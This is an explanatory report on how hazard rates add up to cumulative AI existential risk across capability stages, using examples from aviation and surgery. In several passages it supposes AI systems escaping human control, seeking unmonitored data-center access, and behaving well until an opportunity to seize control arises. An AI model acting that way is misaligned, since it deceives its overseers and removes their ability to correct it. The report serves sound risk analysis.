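# Hazard rates and cumulative existential risk across the stages of AI capability

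## What a hazard rate is and how it adds up to total risk

Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI systems cause human extinction or another loss from which humanity could never recover. Researchers and forecasters estimate it as a hazard rate or as a total. The hazard rate is the risk per month, or per step in capability, while companies run systems of a given capability. The total is the chance over a whole period, such as the years until 2100.

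A short period with a high hazard rate can carry less total risk than a longer period with a lower rate. Suppose AI development passes through a single month at a rate of 5 percent a month, and then through a year at 1 percent a month. The rate is five times higher during the month, but the total risk is about 11 percent for the year and only about 5 percent for the month. Deciding when to watch AI systems most closely requires the rate, while deciding whether to accept the risk of the whole period requires the total.

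The mathematics that links hazard rates to total risk is short and comes from the study of deaths, marriages and births. Defining the catastrophe is harder. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts human extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count only a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently brings global welfare to about zero. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a model of how regulators might slow AI development, counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

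From here on, an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, including irreversible loss of control to AI. If people lost control to AI systems but went on living fairly well, Gan would count that as a catastrophe and Trammell and Aschenbrenner would not, so their probabilities aren't directly interchangeable.

### From a rate to a total

The hazard rate, or hazard, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, writes it as a limit. Let T be the time until the catastrophe, and let Δ be a short interval. Then

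λ(t) = the limit, as Δ shrinks to zero, of Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δ, given T ≥ t) / Δ

Because of the condition "given T ≥ t", the hazard at a given time can be high even when the unconditional probability of the event at that time is low. For example, a newborn has a tiny chance of dying at the age of 103 because few people live that long, but the hazard at 103 is very high because most people who reach that age die soon afterwards.

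The survival probability S is the chance of getting through a period without the catastrophe. To find it from the hazard, cut the period into n short slices of length Δ. Within slice number j, the chance of catastrophe is about λⱼΔ, given that none has happened before, so the chance of getting through that slice is about 1 − λⱼΔ. Humanity survives the period only if it survives every slice, which means multiplying:

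S ≈ (1 − λ₁Δ) × (1 − λ₂Δ) × … × (1 − λₙΔ)

The survival probabilities can be multiplied even if the slices are not independent, because each probability is conditional on humanity having survived the earlier slices.

Now take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a small number x, ln(1 − x) is very nearly −x, with an error of about x²/2. So ln S is close to −(λ₁Δ + λ₂Δ + … + λₙΔ). There are n errors, each of about (λΔ)²/2, and together they shrink in proportion to Δ, so finer slicing removes them. What remains in the brackets is the hazard summed over the whole period, or in the language of calculus its integral. This is the cumulative hazard, H. Undoing the logarithm gives

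S = e^(−H)

and the cumulative risk P, the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period, is whatever survival leaves over:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In lecture slides, the biostatistician Breheny gives the same limit and notes that it holds for any continuous hazard, however it rises and falls. Rodríguez derives the formula more quickly with calculus. The probability density of the event at time t equals the hazard multiplied by the chance of surviving until t, and it is also the rate at which S falls. So the hazard is the rate at which ln S falls, and adding it up starting from S = 1 gives the same formula.

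In this report, "cumulative risk" always means the probability P. Rodríguez mentions the term as a second name for H, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it as their only name for H. In their usage, a cumulative risk of 1.39 is possible and corresponds to a probability of 75 percent.

### When monthly percentages add up

Gan works through the simplest conversion, in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and a total risk of P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding up the monthly percentages gives 12 percent, which overstates the risk by less than one percentage point. The sum is too high because the second month's 1 percent applies only to the 99 percent of cases in which nothing happened in the first month, and each later month's applies to a smaller share still.

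The overshoot is roughly H²/2. At an H of 0.2 it comes to about two percentage points, which hardly matters beside the uncertainty in any estimate of AI risk. At larger values the shortcut stops making sense:

| Hazard per month | Duration | Cumulative hazard H | Sum of monthly percentages | Cumulative risk P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 year | 0.12 | 12% | 11.3% |
| 0.01 | 5 years | 0.60 | 60% | 45.1% |
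| 0.01 | 10 years | 1.20 | 120% | 69.9% |
| 1.20 | 1 month | 1.20 | 120% | 69.9% |

The bottom two rows have the same H and therefore the same P, although one describes a decade and the other a month.

The last row also has a hazard above 1 a month, which is possible because a hazard is a rate, not a probability, and its size depends on the unit of time. A hazard of 1.20 a month is the same as 0.04 a day. Under a constant hazard, the average wait until the event is 1 divided by the hazard, as Rodríguez shows, so 1.20 a month means an average wait of about 25 days. There is still about a 30 percent chance that the event doesn't happen within a month.

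H can exceed 1. The course page *The cumulative hazard* interprets H as the average number of times the event would happen if it could repeat, so an H of 1.20 means an average of 1.2 catastrophes in an imaginary world that recovers instantly from each. P is the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it stays below 100 percent.

The figure of 1.20 a month comes from Gan's scenario, in which the hazard rate climbs to that level at the end of a very fast period of AI progress. The figure depends on the judgments that went into the scenario, which Gan explicitly says are not estimates. Readers need names for the stages that AI passes through to follow the scenario.

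### The stages of capability

A stage is a stretch of development between two capability milestones. The most useful milestones here come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build general AI. If the system were brought back to the present and given 5 percent of the company's computing power, it would have to do the work without human coders as fast as human coders would without AI help.

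Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system qualifies here if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips.

The group's milestone between these two is an AI researcher that matches the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments and makes human AI researchers unnecessary. Artificial superintelligence comes after all three, and the group defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

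The takeoff period runs from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, so AI development has three broad stages: before, during and after takeoff. The AI Futures Project places both milestones in the future. In its *How to pace the US frontier*, team members give median dates for Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. The second milestone is vaguer because the group's model tracks ability at AI research and converts it into ability at everything else, a conversion the group calls very rough.

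The same post gives an example for the takeoff period. At full speed, the period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group says that these numbers are illustrative and that it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to keep AI under control.

This total of 75 percent over 18 months corresponds to a cumulative hazard of H = −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.386. Dividing H by 18 months gives an average hazard of 0.077 a month. Dividing the 75 percent itself by 18 months gives 0.042 a month, which is too low by nearly half, because a hazard of 0.042 a month over 18 months produces an H of 0.75 and a cumulative risk of only 53 percent.

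### Three different numbers for the same stage

An average of 0.077 a month is a poor estimate of the hazard in any particular month if danger grows with ability. Gan starts from the same 18 months and 75 percent total risk, but assumes that the hazard rises steeply as systems improve, from 0.0047 a month at the beginning to 1.20 at the end. Ability also grows slowly at first and then quickly, so AI is halfway between the two milestones only at month 15.1. Gan assumes that a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes before that date and three quarters after it.

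From these figures one can calculate the cumulative hazard of each part, in the top row below, and then three further numbers that people often confuse with each other:

| | First 15.1 months | Last 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard H | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Average hazard rate, per month | 0.023 | 0.36 |
| Chance of catastrophe, given that humanity reaches this part | 29% | 65% |
| Chance of catastrophe in this part, seen from the start of takeoff | 29% | 46% |

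The hazard rate measures risk per unit of time, and it is about sixteen times as high in the final stretch as in the first. Because the final stretch is much shorter, the chance of catastrophe during it, given that it is reached, is 65 percent, about 2.2 times the 29 percent chance for the first stretch. Seen from the start, the chance that the catastrophe happens in the final stretch is lower, because in 29 percent of cases it has already happened by month 15.1. Multiplying the remaining 71 percent by 65 percent gives 46 percent, about 1.6 times the chance for the first stretch.

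The figures in the bottom row add up to the total risk, 29 + 46 = 75 percent. Adding the row above instead gives 94 percent, an easy mistake to make when a forecaster lists a risk for each stage without saying whether it assumes survival up to that point. Cumulative hazards also add, 0.35 + 1.04 = 1.39, so it's convenient to do the sums in H and convert to a probability at the end.

The word "danger" is ambiguous in the same way. Gan writes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. That is correct for cumulative hazard, but those months account for only about 61 percent of the total probability (46 of 75 percentage points).

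An estimate made from today, rather than from the start of takeoff, must also include the chance of reaching the takeoff period at all. If that chance were 80 percent, the 46 percent would fall to 37 percent. A catastrophe could stop humanity from getting there, but so could a ban or a technical obstacle that nobody overcomes. A low estimate made from today may therefore reflect doubt that takeoff will ever happen, even if the risk during takeoff would be high. Rodríguez makes a similar distinction between the marriage rate among everyone and the higher rate among people who will eventually marry, and a researcher has to specify which of them a number describes.

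Just as some people never marry, a catastrophe may never happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. A constant hazard above zero fails this condition however small it is, because its cumulative total grows without limit over endless time.

### Cumulative and accumulative

Cumulative risk is different from what Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis. Her paper contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks and the loss of trust in institutions build up and weaken society's resilience until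 some trigger causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

Cumulative risk is the probability that an event happens at some point during a period, whatever its cause, while accumulative risk refers to one kind of cause, damage that builds up over time. A decisive takeover therefore has a cumulative risk even if no damage builds up beforehand. Similarly, a constant hazard of 0.01 a month produces a cumulative risk of about 70% over a decade, even if society is as healthy in the last month as in the first.

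It seems reasonable to infer from Kasirzadeh's account that the hazard of an accumulative catastrophe typically starts low and climbs as damage mounts, because a shock that a healthy society would absorb can bring down a weakened one. The formulas still apply, since they work for a hazard of any shape. Kasirzadeh assigns no probabilities to her hypotheses and leaves the probabilistic treatment to separate work.

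### Dating a catastrophe

A hazard is the chance that something happens now, so defining it requires a rule for when a catastrophe happens. Here, a catastrophe counts as happening when it becomes irreversible, even if the deaths or the visible collapse come years later.

Kokotajlo argues for a rule of this kind in *The date of AI Takeover*. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. In his example, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. The AI might need years to conquer the world, but he considers the outcome already settled. He quotes Ord, who also recommends focusing on the time when people can still act.

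The choice of dating rule changes which stage the risk is assigned to. Suppose AI systems gain irreversible control in month 17 of the takeoff period and large numbers of people die two years later. Dating the catastrophe to the loss of control puts it in the takeoff period. Dating it to the deaths puts it in the next stage, which makes the takeoff period look safe and the hazard seem to peak when it is too late to act. Total risk over a period that includes both dates is the same under either rule.

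The moment is hard to identify in practice. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover would probably involve many steps, each giving AI a little more power. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, is unmistakable but may come long after governments have lost the ability to intervene. The group prefers early markers, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data center, though it concedes that these are vaguer and may be harder to agree on. Kokotajlo also allows that humans might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

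Accumulative catastrophes are the hardest to date. One could be dated to its trigger or, if society was already so fragile that some shock was bound to destroy it, to the earlier point of no return. If the decline takes three years and the takeoff period lasts eighteen months, dating the catastrophe to the start of the decline rather than the end can put it in a different stage. For such catastrophes, the dating rule affects the total risk less than it affects how that risk is divided among stages.

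## Comparing a short dangerous stage with a long moderate one

Once a dating rule has assigned every catastrophe to a stage, the riskiest stage depends on what forecasters measure. In an example with invented numbers, stage A lasts 36 months at a hazard of 1 percent a month, and stage B lasts 2 months at 10 percent a month.

Stage A lasts 36 months at a hazard rate of 0.01 per month, which gives a cumulative hazard of H = 36 × 0.01 = 0.36 and a cumulative risk of 30.2 percent. Stage B lasts 2 months at 0.10 per month, which gives H = 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 and a cumulative risk of 18.1 percent. B's hazard rate is ten times as high, but A carries more risk overall because it lasts eighteen times as long. Over the full 38 months, H is 0.56 and the cumulative risk is 42.9 percent.

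At a hazard rate of 10 percent a month, stage B would have to last 3.6 months to match stage A's H of 0.36. It lasts two months, a little over half that long.

### Four measures of the riskiest stage

People who call one stage riskier than another may mean any of four quantities. The peak hazard is the highest hazard rate during the stage. The share of H is the stage's cumulative hazard divided by that of the whole period. The probability on arrival is the chance of catastrophe during the stage, given that humanity reaches it. The probability from today is the chance, estimated before either stage begins, that catastrophe happens during that stage.

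| Measure | Stage A | Stage B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak hazard, per month | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Share of H | 64% | 36% |
| Probability on arrival | 30.2% | 18.1% |
| Probability from today, if A comes first | 30.2% | 12.6% |
| Probability from today, if B comes first | 24.8% | 18.1% |

Only a stage's probability of catastrophe as seen from today depends on the order of the stages. If A comes first, there is a 69.8 percent chance of getting through it, so B adds 69.8 percent of 18.1 percent, or 12.6 percentage points. If B comes first, it adds the full 18.1 points, and A's contribution falls from 30.2 points to 24.8. The total is 42.9 percent either way, because the two cumulative hazards have the same sum.

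Shares of H add up however finely the period is divided. Each of stage A's three years contributes 21.4 percent of the total H, and together they contribute 64 percent. Probabilities on arrival don't add up, because each year of A has a probability on arrival of 11.3 percent, which would sum to 33.9 percent over three years, while the risk of the whole stage is 30.2 percent.

### Protecting a month and protecting a stage

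Suppose a team of inspectors could reduce the hazard to zero, but only for one month. In stage A this would remove 0.01 from H and cut total risk by 0.6 points, from 42.9 to 42.3 percent. In stage B it would remove 0.10 from H and cut total risk by 6.0 points. Scarce, temporary protection therefore reduces total risk most when it is used at peak hazard.

Other protections last as long as the stage does. Better containment software, for example, might halve the hazard throughout a stage. Doing so in stage A lowers the total H from 0.56 to 0.38 and cuts total risk by 11.3 percentage points, while doing so in stage B cuts total risk by 6.0 points. Share of H is the better guide here, and it favors A. The program for stage A reduces risk more per dollar as long as it costs less than about 1.9 times as much as the program for stage B.

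However, many protections cost more the longer they run. If halving the hazard requires a fixed number of auditors every month, stage A needs eighteen times as many auditor-months as stage B for less than twice the benefit. A regulator should then cover stage B first and spend any remaining budget on stage A. The regulator therefore needs to know whether a protection has a fixed or a monthly cost, which can't be determined from the shape of the hazard.

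The probability on arrival matters to someone deciding whether to enter a stage. A government that has come safely through A and is about to permit B faces a risk of 18.1 percent, and the 30.2 percent risk it faced in A no longer bears on the decision.

A forecaster who wants to know when a catastrophe is most likely needs the probability from today, but that probability is a poor guide to spending. If A comes first, its probability from today is 30.2 percent, but eliminating A would lower total risk by only 24.8 points, from 42.9 to 18.1 percent. The gap between 30.2 and 24.8 consists of cases in which humanity would escape a catastrophe in A and then suffer one in B. The reduction in total risk from eliminating a stage always equals the amount that the stage would contribute if it came last.

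With the same correction, halving B's hazard reduces total risk by the same amount whichever stage comes first. If B comes first, halving its hazard prevents a catastrophe in B in 8.6 percent of cases, but a catastrophe then happens in A in 30.2 percent of those cases, so total risk falls by 6.0 percentage points. If A comes first, there is only a 69.8 percent chance of reaching B, so total risk again falls by 6.0 points.

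### When the short stage carries more risk

Stage B has the larger cumulative hazard when its hazard multiplied by its length exceeds A's hazard multiplied by A's length. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

(hazard of B ÷ hazard of A) > (length of A ÷ length of B)

In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 18, so stage A contributes more to the total H. The next table holds stage A fixed and varies the hazard and length of stage B. Each entry is B's share of H.

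| Length of B | 0.05 a month | 0.10 a month | 0.20 a month | 0.40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| 2 months | 22% | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| 4 months | 36% | 53% | 69% | 82% |
| 6 months | 45% | 63% | 77% | 87% |

Doubling B's hazard has the same effect as doubling its length, so the same figures recur along the diagonals. If the estimate of either one is too low by a factor of two, correcting it raises B's share from 36 percent to 53 percent and reverses the ranking. Forecasts of both quantities for AI are uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

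The probability on arrival has the same break-even length, since a larger H always means a larger probability. For the probability from today, the break-even length depends on the order of the stages. It is 5.7 months for B if A comes first and 2.6 months if B comes first. A first stage with a cumulative risk above 50 percent always has the largest probability from today, because less than half of the probability remains for the later stages.

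If the hazard varies within a stage, the condition applies to the average hazard of each stage. A hazard that keeps doubling at a regular interval has a simpler test. Suppose the hazard doubles every D months over a period of T months. The share of H that falls in the last τ months is

(1 − 2^(−τ/D)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−T/D))

When τ equals D, the numerator is one half and the denominator is slightly less than 1, so the share is slightly more than half. The final stretch accounts for more than half of the total whenever it lasts at least as long as the hazard's doubling time.

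By the formula, the last two months of a 38-month period account for 12 percent of H if the hazard doubles every year, 21 percent if it doubles every six months, and half only if it doubles every two months. Nineteen doublings in 38 months would multiply the hazard by more than 500,000, so it is implausible that a steady climb would make such a short stage dominate. A sudden jump near the end is more plausible.

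In Gan's takeoff scenario, the last 2.9 months easily meet the condition because Gan assumed that most of the hazard comes late. They are about a fifth as long as the preceding stretch but have about sixteen times its average hazard.

In air travel, the short stage has measurably more total risk than the long one. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), landing takes up about 1 percent of a 1.5-hour flight and cruising 57 percent. Of the 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025, 11 happened during landing and 3 during cruising. The hazard per minute is therefore about 200 times as high during landing, which outweighs the cruise being 57 times as long.

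Landing also had more deaths on board than cruising, 270 to 68. The later part of the climb had more than either, with 347 deaths in three fatal accidents. The number of accidents is the closer comparison for existential risk, where any single catastrophe is a total loss.

### A risky operation and years of disease

Surgery combines a short period of high risk with years of lower risk, and doctors have counted the deaths in both. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill. Surgeons can repair it through an incision in the abdomen. *Five-year results of endovascular aortic repair used according to instructions for use* reports that, in a small group of patients, 3.4 percent died within 30 days of this open repair, 9 percent within a year and 23.8 percent within five years.

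These percentages convert to an H of 0.035 for the first month and 0.272 for the five years. The hazard in the first month was nearly nine times the average over the following 59 months, close to the ratio between stages B and A, but that month contributed only 13 percent of the five-year H. Preventing every death in the first month would have lowered five-year mortality only from 23.8 to about 21 percent.

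Surgeons have come close to making this improvement with endovascular repair, in which they insert a graft through an artery instead of opening the abdomen. None of the study's endovascular patients died within 30 days. Over five years, 27.6 percent died, slightly more than after open repair, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. *Comparison of Outcomes in Elective Endovascular Aortic Repair vs Open Surgical Repair*, a far larger study of 17,683 patients, found no significant difference in long-term mortality in up to 13.8 years of follow-up.

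This result arose partly because the first month accounted for only a small share of H. Early endovascular grafts could also leak, move or let the aneurysm rupture later, so a higher hazard afterwards may have offset some of the gain in the first month. Something similar could happen with AI if a measure that made the dangerous months safer left a weakness behind.

The decision whether to operate at all is a different comparison, because the patient doesn't have to go through both stages. The operation is a short dangerous stage that the patient accepts in order to lower the hazard of the long one. For the untreated disease, *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* gives yearly rupture rates from a pooled analysis of 1,514 patients who were too ill for surgery. Dividing the operation's H of 0.035 by each rate shows how long a patient can leave the aneurysm alone before the accumulated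 hazard of rupture matches that of the operation:

| Diameter of aneurysm | Rupture rate per year | Time to match the operation | Chance of rupture in five years at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 6.0 cm | 3.5% | 12 months | 16% |
| 6.1 to 7.0 cm | 4.1% | 10 months | 19% |
| Over 7.0 cm | 6.3% | 7 months | 27% |

An operation on a 5.8 cm aneurysm carries about twelve times the hazard of a month without treatment. A patient who expects to live for many years should generally still accept it, but a patient with six months to live should not.

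The comparison is rough because the patients in the pooled analysis were sicker than people who have surgery, and because some patients survive a rupture. Surgeons offered an emergency operation to 54 of the 171 patients whose aneurysms burst, and 58 percent of those who had it died. Counting only fatal ruptures would therefore lengthen the break-even times somewhat. The primer also cites a series from about 50 years earlier that is consistent with the table. In that series, 49 percent of patients with aneurysms over 6 cm were alive five years after repair, compared with 17 percent of those whom doctors only observed.

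The long stage is less dangerous for smaller aneurysms, so the advantage of operating should shrink. The review *Aneurysms* reports that survival was similar with early surgery and with regular monitoring for diameters between 4.0 and 5.5 cm. Mortality was lower in the early-surgery group after eight years, but the review attributes this mainly to lifestyle changes, especially in smoking.

The result also depends on how long researchers count deaths. A trial called STICH randomly assigned 1,212 patients with weak hearts and blocked arteries to bypass surgery plus drugs or to drugs alone. *Role of Coronary Revascularization in Patients with Ischemic Heart Disease* notes that cardiovascular deaths were more frequent in the surgery group early on. *Understanding the role of coronary artery revascularization* reports that after a median of 56 months, 36 percent of the surgery group and 41 percent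 of the drug group had died, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By a median of 9.8 years, the death rate was 16 percent lower in the surgery group, a statistically significant difference.

Random assignment makes STICH stronger evidence than the aneurysm figures, which come from different groups of patients. Anyone who had judged the operation by its first months would have rejected it. A forecaster who stops counting risk at the end of a dangerous stage of AI development can likewise judge a path too harshly or too favorably.

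Kidney transplants follow the same pattern over a shorter time. Among patients with kidney failure caused by lupus, *Kidney Transplantation Improves Survival in Lupus Nephritis With End-Stage Kidney Disease* found a higher hazard of death soon after the transplant and a lower one for the rest of the study. In a Belgian group aged 45 to 64, *Does kidney transplantation with a standard or expanded criteria donor* found that mortality over about four and a half years was 8 to 10 percent with a transplant, depending on the type of donor, and 16 percent for patients who stayed on dialysis. Patients healthy enough for a transplant may have done better anyway, although the estimates are adjusted for age, sex and the original disease.

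### What makes a stage short

The A and B example treats a stage's hazard and length as independent. In practice, whatever makes a stage short may also change its hazard, in which case changing only the length in the calculation would give the wrong risk.

Halving a stage's length lowers total risk only if its hazard less than doubles. Suppose stage B shrinks from two months to one. If the company retires the dangerous system early, the hazard stays at 0.10 a month, B's H falls to 0.10 and total risk falls from 42.9 to 36.9 percent. If the company does the same risky work in half the time, the hazard doubles to 0.20 a month and total risk doesn't change. If haste also makes each piece of work more dangerous, for example because the company skips tests, the hazard might triple to 0.30 a month and total risk would rise to 48.3 percent.

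There are reasons to expect the hazard to rise when AI development speeds up. In Gan's takeoff scenario, research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. The lab's growing stock of chips accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and more capable AI systems doing the research account for the remaining factor of ten. Gan also expects more capable systems to be more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. Rising capability is therefore the main reason the stage is short and one reason its hazard is high, although both effects are assumptions of the model.

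The AI Futures Project also considers a fast takeoff riskier. It expects rapid change to make even a limit of 1 percent a month extremely hard to meet, and it says companies may need plans for a training run that produces a more capable system than expected, or for models trying to get unmonitored access to a data center. A company has less time to write and rehearse such plans in a two-month stage than in a twenty-month one. This is a judgment about how companies would cope, and the group doesn't quantify how much speed alone adds to the hazard.

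The group also wants to lengthen the later part of takeoff, because more capable AI systems could help with safety research during the extra time. But a third month in stage B at the same hazard would raise total risk from 42.9 to 48.3 percent. The extra month would have to cut B's average hazard by a third, from 0.10 to 0.067 a month, to leave total risk unchanged, and by more than that to reduce it.

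## Risk from staying at a level and risk from moving to the next

A third month in stage B raised total risk because the calculation assumed that danger builds up with every month spent there. Other dangers depend on how many times developers move to a new level, regardless of how long they stay at each one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and a step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new one.

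The usual example of a state risk is an asteroid impact. According to the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk*, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone learns to deflect it. The clearest example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI. The danger starts when the transition starts, and the total risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes.

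Other things being equal, people should reduce a state risk as early as they can, since every year of delay is another year of exposure. This reason for acting early doesn't apply to a step risk. Postponing the step helps if people use the time to make it safer, but otherwise it may achieve nothing.

Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, although EA Forum lists an earlier mention in Beckstead's 2013 talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, which discusses whether to prepare for specific pivotal challenges or strengthen humanity's general ability to cope. EA Forum also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-caused risks tend to be step risks, and Toby Ord estimates that human-caused risks are far larger. The link between a risk's origin and its type is loose, since nuclear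 war is a human-caused state risk. The conclusion still holds on Ord's figures, because he rates nuclear war about a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe this century.

### Why a step has no yearly rate

A step may take almost no time, so there is no natural period over which to measure its hazard rate. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) treats a step risk as an impulse, an infinitely tall and infinitely narrow spike in the hazard with a finite area. On a graph of survival, a state risk produces a gradual decline and a step risk produces a sudden drop. If the chance of getting through the step is w, the survival probability falls to w times its previous value, and the step adds −ln(w) to the cumulative hazard H. A step with a 10 percent risk adds about 0.105 to H whether it takes a day or a year.

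Dividing that 0.105 by a period of time gives a rate that depends on the period chosen. The rate is 10.5 percent a year averaged over one year, about 1 percent a year over a decade and about 0.1 percent a year over a century, though the step is equally dangerous in all three cases. Averaging also hides when the risk occurs. The century average implies a risk of about 0.5 percent in every five-year period, but the actual risk is 10 percent in the period that contains the step and zero in the other nineteen.

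A yearly figure makes sense when nobody knows the date of the step, but it combines the risk of the step with the chance that someone attempts it that year. Suppose a step carries a 50 percent risk, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that someone attempts it, if nobody has yet. The hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If the chance of an attempt doubled, the hazard would start at 2 percent, although the step would be no more dangerous.

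The hazard also fades, because humanity takes the step only once. After 200 years someone has almost certainly attempted it, and the cumulative risk is about 49 percent, compared with 87 percent for a true state risk of 1 percent a year. A forecaster who mistakes a step of unknown date for a state risk will greatly overstate the long-run danger.

### Sorting the dangers of AI

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts AI catastrophes by whether they happen before an AI starts improving itself, during takeoff or after an AI has taken over. This ordering doesn't show whether waiting at a given level adds risk, so one has to examine each danger separately.

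Operating a deployed model looks like a state risk. Every day of use brings new tasks and users, so running the model for twice as long gives it about twice as many chances to do something irreversible.

However, training may already have determined most of the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has goals that would lead it to seize control. If it does, the hazard is 0.5 a month, and if it doesn't, the hazard is zero. An outsider who doesn't know which is true would estimate the hazard at 5 percent a month at first, and at about 0.3 percent after six months without incident, because a dangerous model would probably have acted by then. Total risk never exceeds 10 percent, however long the model runs, so the danger behaves like a step risk spread over several months.

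Months without an incident are weaker evidence of safety if the company keeps giving the model new tools and wider access, or if a dangerous model would behave well until it had a good opportunity to cause harm. Since companies often expand what a model can do after release, it seems best to treat the risk from operating it mainly as a state risk, which adds up for as long as the model runs.

Training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows in advance mainly creates step risk, the risk from moving to the next level. A company that waits a year before starting faces none of this risk during the wait, and training the same model at half the speed doesn't double it.

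The objection is that a trained model does no harm until someone runs it, and running it takes time. Developers also test a model and let it carry out tasks while training continues, so a long training run is itself partly a state. The step risk is whatever risk the developer would incur even if it retired the new model soon after testing it.

The risk that people will misuse released AI systems accumulates over time, as more people get the opportunity each month. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* warns that AI systems useful for research could also help rogue actors engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure.

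But a developer may be unable to undo a release, for instance when anyone can download the model. Suppose misuse carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a month. If the developer withdraws the system after six months, the cumulative risk is 0.6 percent. If copies stay in circulation and remain dangerous for five years, it is 5.8 percent. In that case the risk builds up over time, as a state risk does, but the developer commits the world to all of it in a single step, on the day of release.

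**Rivalry between states** is a state risk for the same reason that nuclear war is. While governments see AI as a route to military dominance, each year of tension is another chance for a crisis to escalate. Rivalry could also be called a step risk, because an attack may be most tempting just before a rival gains a decisive lead, which would tie the danger to particular advances in AI. Rivalry also pushes companies and governments to skip precautions. A forecaster who has already included this effect in the risk of training new models would count it twice by including it here.

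Most of these dangers are therefore mixtures, and a simple formula can represent both parts. For a stage that lasts T months, let s be the cumulative hazard from entering it and λ the average hazard per month of staying in it:

H = s + λT

If half of stage B's H of 0.20 came from entering it, a third month there would raise total risk across both stages to 45.7 percent, rather than the 48.3 percent calculated earlier. If all of it came from entering, total risk would stay at 42.9 percent. Forecasters who agree on the risk of a stage can therefore disagree about whether lengthening it is dangerous.

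### Steps in quick succession and delayed failures

A rapid series of small step risks is hard to tell apart from a state risk. If a company trains a new model every month and each one carries a 1 percent step risk, the cumulative risk over a year is 11.4 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a month.

A pause in training would help distinguish step risk from state risk. If the company trained no new models for half the year but kept the old ones running, step risk would fall to 5.9 percent, while state risk would stay at 11.3 percent. In practice a pause would probably remove only part of the risk, and comparing the part removed with the part that remained would give a rough measure of s and λ. Nobody can make that comparison directly for existential catastrophe, which happens at most once, so researchers would have to rely on lesser incidents.

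Total risk depends on the number of transitions as well as the risk of each. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes his discussion of brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Developing emulations first might be safer than going straight to AI, but a second transition to AI might follow. With invented figures of 10 percent for emulation and 15 percent for the later transition to AI, the total risk would be 23.5 percent, higher than a 20 percent risk from going straight to AI. Bostrom thinks the second transition could be less explosive because emulations would already be fast and numerous, but he leaves it unclear whether developing emulations first would be safer overall.

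Some steps can cause a catastrophe long after people take them. Suppose a company trains a model in March with a flaw that nobody notices, and the model escapes human control in September. Under the dating rule adopted earlier, the catastrophe happens in September, when it becomes irreversible, but the step in March caused it. Between the two dates, someone could still find the flaw and shut the model down.

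Surgeons deal with this by counting any death within 30 days against the operation. A similar window for AI would have to be long enough to catch slow failures, and nobody knows how long that is. If the window were six months and the company trained a model every month, the outcomes of the latest six steps would always be unknown. At a risk of 1 percent each, their combined H would be about 0.06, which a record without failures could not rule out. The hazard would also continue for up to six months after training stopped, so during a short pause, step risks would look like state risks.

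### Putting off the step

McAleese (2022) used this distinction in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* to ask whether humanity should want superintelligence sooner or later. He treated its creation as a single step, with total risk increasing sharply when the first such system appears. Total risk then stops rising, either because a catastrophe has happened or because a system that shares human goals prevents any other catastrophe. Delay makes this increase smaller by giving safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to other existential risks.

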